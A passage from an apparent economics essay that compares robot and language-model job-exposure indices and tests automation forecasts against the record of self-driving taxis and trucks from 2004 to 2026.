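| Kind of work | Anthropic | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and warehouse work | High | +1.01 (transport and moving materials) |
| General repair | Low | +0.92 (installation and repair) |
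| Nursing | Low | +0.06 (healthcare practitioners) |

Repair work requires steady hands, dexterity and a good sense of space, which are closely related to what robots are meant to do, so Sartor and colleagues score it almost as high as driving. But Anthropic scores it low because no robot has been shown to find its way around an unfamiliar boiler and fix it.

This difference makes the indices more useful together. Jobs that score high on both, such as driving, are exposed to machines that already exist, while jobs that score high only on Sartor and colleagues' index would become exposed if robots had better hands and worked better in unfamiliar places. An apprentice repairer could reasonably worry less about the next five years than an apprentice driver, but may not be safe for an entire career.

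Both indices appeared in autumn 2026, too recently for their forecasts to have been tested against later data. The 50-year backtest is encouraging for Anthropic's method, but the other index has no equivalent. Repair jobs would be a good place to compare the two indices, because their predictions differ so much there.

### Combining robots and language models

Exposure to robots is almost the reverse of exposure to AI software. Across 22 job families, Sartor and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between their ranking of exposure to robots and one based on Felten and colleagues' scores for language modelling. The affected places differ as well. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low exposure to robots, but 58% are in industries with high exposure to AI.

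Adding these standardised scores together would be a mistake, because a high score for one technology cancels out a low score for the other. Construction scores 1.12 for robots and −1.33 for AI, a total of −0.21. Legal work scores −1.43 and 1.39, a total of −0.04. Healthcare practitioners, who are close to average on both, total 0.18. These totals make all three groups look about equally exposed, although construction is near the top of the robot ranking and legal work is near the top of the AI ranking.

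A better method combines the scores task by task and uses whichever technology does better:

combined exposure = sum over tasks of (time share × the higher of the robot score and the language-model score)

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time is exposed to robots, language models or both. Robots account for 34%, so language models alone add about 46%. The remaining 20% is either highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack. Physical tasks that robots can't do fill 12% of working time, so if language models can't do them either, the other 8% is interpersonal work such as counselling or managing people.

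The 80% figure is less solid than it looks because it combines two meanings of exposure. A task usually counts as exposed to language models if a model could speed it up, but it counts as exposed to robots if a robot could do it, even if only in a specially built place and at several times the cost of a person. Combining the two is reasonable for finding gaps in the older indices, but it would exaggerate how much work is about to be automated.

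Calculating an occupation's combined exposure to robots and language models requires task-level data. If an occupation scores 0.6 for robots and 0.5 for language models, its combined exposure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. It is 0.6 if language models can help only with tasks that robots can also do, and 1 if the two sets of tasks overlap as little as possible.

Even the task-by-task method fails when a single task needs both technologies at once. Suppose a stock clerk's job has three tasks:

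| Task | Time | Robot | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Updating records | 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking damaged deliveries | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined exposure is 0.8. To check a damaged delivery, someone has to unpack it, notice what is wrong, look underneath, and decide whether to send it back. A robot could perhaps open the box, and a language model could judge a photograph, but neither can do the task alone, so the task scores 0. Scoring it 1 because each half is feasible would be too generous. If the robot did its part correctly 80% of the time and the model 70%, and their errors were independent, they would complete the task correctly only 56% of the time.

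Many repair and nursing tasks mix judgement and physical handling so closely that a person can't easily leave just one of them to a machine. Developers are trying to combine both abilities in one system by using general AI models to control robots. If they succeed, the exposure of these jobs could rise quickly, and an index that scores robots and language models separately would not show the increase.

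## 2004 to 2026: self-driving vehicles as a test of exposure forecasts

The new robot indices rank driving among the most exposed occupations, but they are too recent to test. Economists and companies have predicted since at least 2004 whether machines would take over driving, often giving dates. These older forecasts can be compared with the US government's annual counts of drivers.

### A left turn against traffic

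*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), which Levy and Murnane adapted from their 2004 book, argued that a computer can take over a task if it has the information in a form it can use and the processing follows rules. Those rules can be explicit steps, or patterns that a statistical model such as a neural network finds in past cases. Turning a truck left against traffic seemed to meet neither condition. The driver watches the street, listens, feels the brake pedal and the steering wheel, and can't explain how he uses all this to decide when to turn. Levy and Murnane put the left turn in their hardest category, along with writing a legal brief.

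They were more careful than their later reputation suggests. In a passage from the book quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a blog post about Google's self-driving car, they say such software is enormously difficult to write "at present", except for highly structured situations.

In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered just over seven miles of the 150-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The 2007 contest took place on the streets of a closed air force base, where the vehicles had to drive in traffic. Google's cars later drove 100,000 miles on public roads in under a year. They then completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the person behind the wheel steering or braking once.

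Within about ten years, machines could do much of what Levy and Murnane had considered so difficult. The two economists knew that models could learn from examples, and described one that predicted mortgage defaults, but they did not expect such learning to extend to driving.

### Forecasts from 2013 to 2018

Frey and Osborne thought in 2013 that detailed maps had removed much of the difficulty. A car could store the whole road network, they wrote, and compare a snowy street with records from the last snowfall. They labelled three driving occupations as automatable themselves, and their classifier then gave all six of these a probability:

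| Occupation | Their own label | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | None | 0.98 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Automatable | 0.89 |
| School bus drivers | None | 0.89 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | None | 0.79 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | Automatable | 0.69 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | Automatable | 0.67 |

Delivery drivers and transit bus drivers scored just below the 0.7 cut-off, so the 47% figure excludes them, even though Frey and Osborne had been confident enough about both occupations to label them by hand. School bus drivers scored much higher than transit bus drivers, although few parents would put young children on a bus with no adult.

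Companies gave dates for when they expected to offer driverless rides. In August 2016, Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day.

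Ford and Lyft missed their target dates. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

### How many drivers there are

The United States had roughly 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2013. By May 2025 the number had risen about 30% to 2,062,040, according to a copy of the official figures in *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*. It fell 0.4% in the final year, from the 2,070,480 reported in *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers salary*, but far too few driverless trucks were on the road to explain the drop. Median pay rose 2% that year. Trucking employment stayed flat in spring 2026, which an industry representative quoted in FreightWaves' *Up, then down* blamed on weak freight rates and rising costs.

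Taxi drivers are harder to count, and the official figures could mislead someone checking the 2013 forecast. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 166,890 in 2011, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, to 188,860 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's 2021 count of 13,950 taxi drivers is 93% lower than the 2016 figure, but it excludes chauffeurs and shuttle drivers, and the pandemic had also cut travel. The estimates also leave out self-employed workers, according to a note in *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, so they would miss most people who drive for Uber or Lyft.

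A broader count, in Data USA's *Taxi drivers & chauffeurs*, shows the workforce growing instead, by 26%, from 277,899 in 2014 to 350,759 in 2017. Ford and Lyft were predicting driverless fleets during those years. Ride-hailing apps changed the job more than any other technology, making rides easier to get and bringing more drivers into the trade.

### Where driverless vehicles operate

By October 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas with about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened only in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The service varies a lot between cities. These estimates are Bloomberg's, as cited in Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), and many are minimums.

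| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 860 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 310 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | Over 900 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 155 |
| Denver | Dozens | 155 |

Los Angeles has about five times as many self-driving cars per square kilometre as Phoenix, so its taxi drivers probably face more competition from them.

California's regulator publishes the most detailed data. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, that is the work of about 2,500 drivers. The US taxi and limousine industry had 363,974 workers in 2024, according to Data USA's *Taxi & limousine service*, so a loss of 2,500 jobs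 would hardly show in national figures, though it could matter a great deal to drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

The effect on those drivers' earnings is still unclear, and official wage data can't show it because they exclude the self-employed. A good study would use the ride-hailing apps' payment records to compare the change in hourly earnings after Waymo opened in a city with the change over the same period in cities where it opened later, such as Denver and Tampa. But Waymo probably chooses cities where demand for rides is growing, so this comparison would understate any harm.

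Driverless trucks are far less common. Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, still called them a rarity in October. Aurora, which developed that truck, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June, according to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. A long-haul driver covering 100,000 miles a year would drive that distance in less than five years.

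Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Its manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Even if each of the 200 trucks replaced three drivers, they would displace only 0.03% of the occupation.

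### Why drivers kept their jobs

Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving car project, thought the early car could drive about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, according to the blog post about the car. At that rate, it would have had a 99.98% chance of completing a 10-mile freeway trip without one. Someone rating the task of driving by a typical trip would have scored it as fully exposed to AI.

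Such a failure rate is unacceptable in a large fleet. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at Thrun's rate they would have made about 670 major mistakes. They actually had 201 collisions, including the most minor contacts, down from 291 in the previous quarter. Improving on the early car this much took more than a decade, partly because engineers have to find the rare situations that cause mistakes, and a car may drive for years before encountering a particular one.

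Companies avoided some of these situations by limiting where the cars drive, which is close to the exception that Levy and Murnane had made for structured situations. A taxi driver's exposure therefore depends on when a company opens service in that driver's city. Waymo's service area in twelve of its metropolitan areas totalled about 3,900 square kilometres in September. In October, Waymo added about 650 square kilometres in five cities within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Service can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August.

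Cost is another obstacle, especially for trucks. Aurora wants at least $0.85 a mile from customers who buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system. The median heavy-truck driver earned $28.19 an hour in 2025, which is $0.56 a mile at an average of 50 miles an hour, or about $0.73 if benefits add 30%. By this rough calculation, the software costs more than the driver. It can still be worth the price because it can keep driving past the 11 hours that US rules allow a driver at the wheel before a long rest, but only if the carrier has enough freight to keep the truck moving. Aurora expects its second-generation hardware to cost less than half as much as the first. In the second quarter of 2026, the company lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million.

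Driverless taxis also drive many miles empty. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. If every mile cost $1 to drive, each mile with a passenger would cost $1.92, compared with $1.70 a quarter earlier. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so empty miles only partly explain why robotaxis haven't undercut them.

The need for remote staff is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, or full-time work for 26 people for the quarter. Waymo needs more remote staff than that to cover busy periods, and others to clean, charge and repair the cars, but far fewer than one person per car.

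California law has held back self-driving trucks more than self-driving taxis. In August 2026, the state's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties. The same month, the state issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to repeal the rules that allow this testing, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Texas has been more permissive, and Volvo and its partners have also started a service there, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

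Finally, drivers do more than drive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines heavy-truck driving as a job that may include unloading. Drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load and handle paperwork. A carrier can keep people for these tasks by having them drive the first and last few miles while a driverless truck covers the highway between two depots. That would turn some long-haul jobs into local ones. Parcel delivery is harder to split up, because a self-driving van still can't carry a parcel to the door.

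### A score for each place and year

A national score hides most of these differences. A moving score for drivers could start with this formula:

exposure in a place and year = share of time spent driving × share of that driving on routes open to driverless vehicles

It treats tasks other than driving as unexposed. A route is open if the technology works there and the law allows it. The percentages in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

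| Driver | Time spent driving | Driving on open routes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi driver in San Francisco, 2013 | 85% | 0% | 0 |
| Taxi driver in San Francisco, 2026 | 85% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Taxi driver in a city without robotaxis, 2026 | 85% | 0% | 0 |
| Truck driver between Dallas and Houston, 2026 | 70% | 90% | 0.63 |
| Driver of a logging truck on forest roads, 2026 | 70% | 0% | 0 |

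If 1% of truck drivers worked on routes like the one between Dallas and Houston and the rest scored 0, the national average would be 0.006. Neither that average nor a score near 0.8 would be a good guide for both groups of drivers.

The share of a city's trips that a robotaxi service could offer can also rise faster than its service area. Suppose the service covers half of the city's addresses and people travel at random between addresses. Only a quarter of trips then start and end inside the area, so extending the service to every address would quadruple the trips it could offer. Real trips are often short, which makes the increase smaller, but a taxi driver's exposure could still rise sharply after a modest expansion.

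Sartor and colleagues publish a robot exposure score for each US county. They average the scores of the county's industries, weighted by 2019 employment there. This shows where truck drivers and warehouse workers are concentrated, and so which places would be affected most if robots worked equally well everywhere. But a truck-driving job counts the same in Texas as in Alaska, regardless of which routes are open to self-driving trucks. Combining the county scores with a regularly updated map of those routes would fix this.

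### Wrong or early?

The dates in the company forecasts passed without the predictions coming true. Levy and Murnane underestimated the technology, but someone who chose trucking in 2004 because of their example would have done well, since trucking companies were still hiring two decades later.

Frey and Osborne's forecast is harder to judge because it concerned what machines could do and had a longer horizon, to 2033. They were right that driverless taxis were feasible, at least in some cities. Their forecast for heavy trucks should be judged by whether machines can do the whole job on most routes by 2033.

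Large job losses by then would require the driverless truck fleet to grow extraordinarily fast. If each driverless truck did the work of two people, replacing half of today's heavy-truck drivers would take about 515,000 trucks. To reach that number from 200 in seven years, the fleet would have to double about every seven months. Such growth is conceivable, since Waymo plans to grow slightly faster than that, from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. But Waymo also announced 20,000 cars in 2018 and has not reached that number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projected that employment would instead grow by 4% between 2022 and 2032.

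If the forecasts were wrong only about timing, driverless vehicles should need less help as they spread, and customers should fill the added cars. The evidence on both is mixed. Waymo's collision rate has fallen, but its cars needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The miles they drove in California nearly doubled in a year, while weekly rides in September were only about 8% above April's peak. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although some of the driving without passengers could be preparation for new areas. If weak demand is limiting growth, better driving software won't remove that limit.

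Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large US carrier, could provide a more direct test of the forecasts for trucks. Under a preliminary agreement, it plans to put 500 Aurora trucks into service in 2027 and 2028. If it then hires fewer drivers than similar carriers without driverless trucks, the predictions of job loss will seem to have been right but too early. If the trucks work well and Hirschbach keeps hiring as many people, either for local driving or because it carries more freight, forecasters will have correctly predicted the technology but not its effect on jobs.
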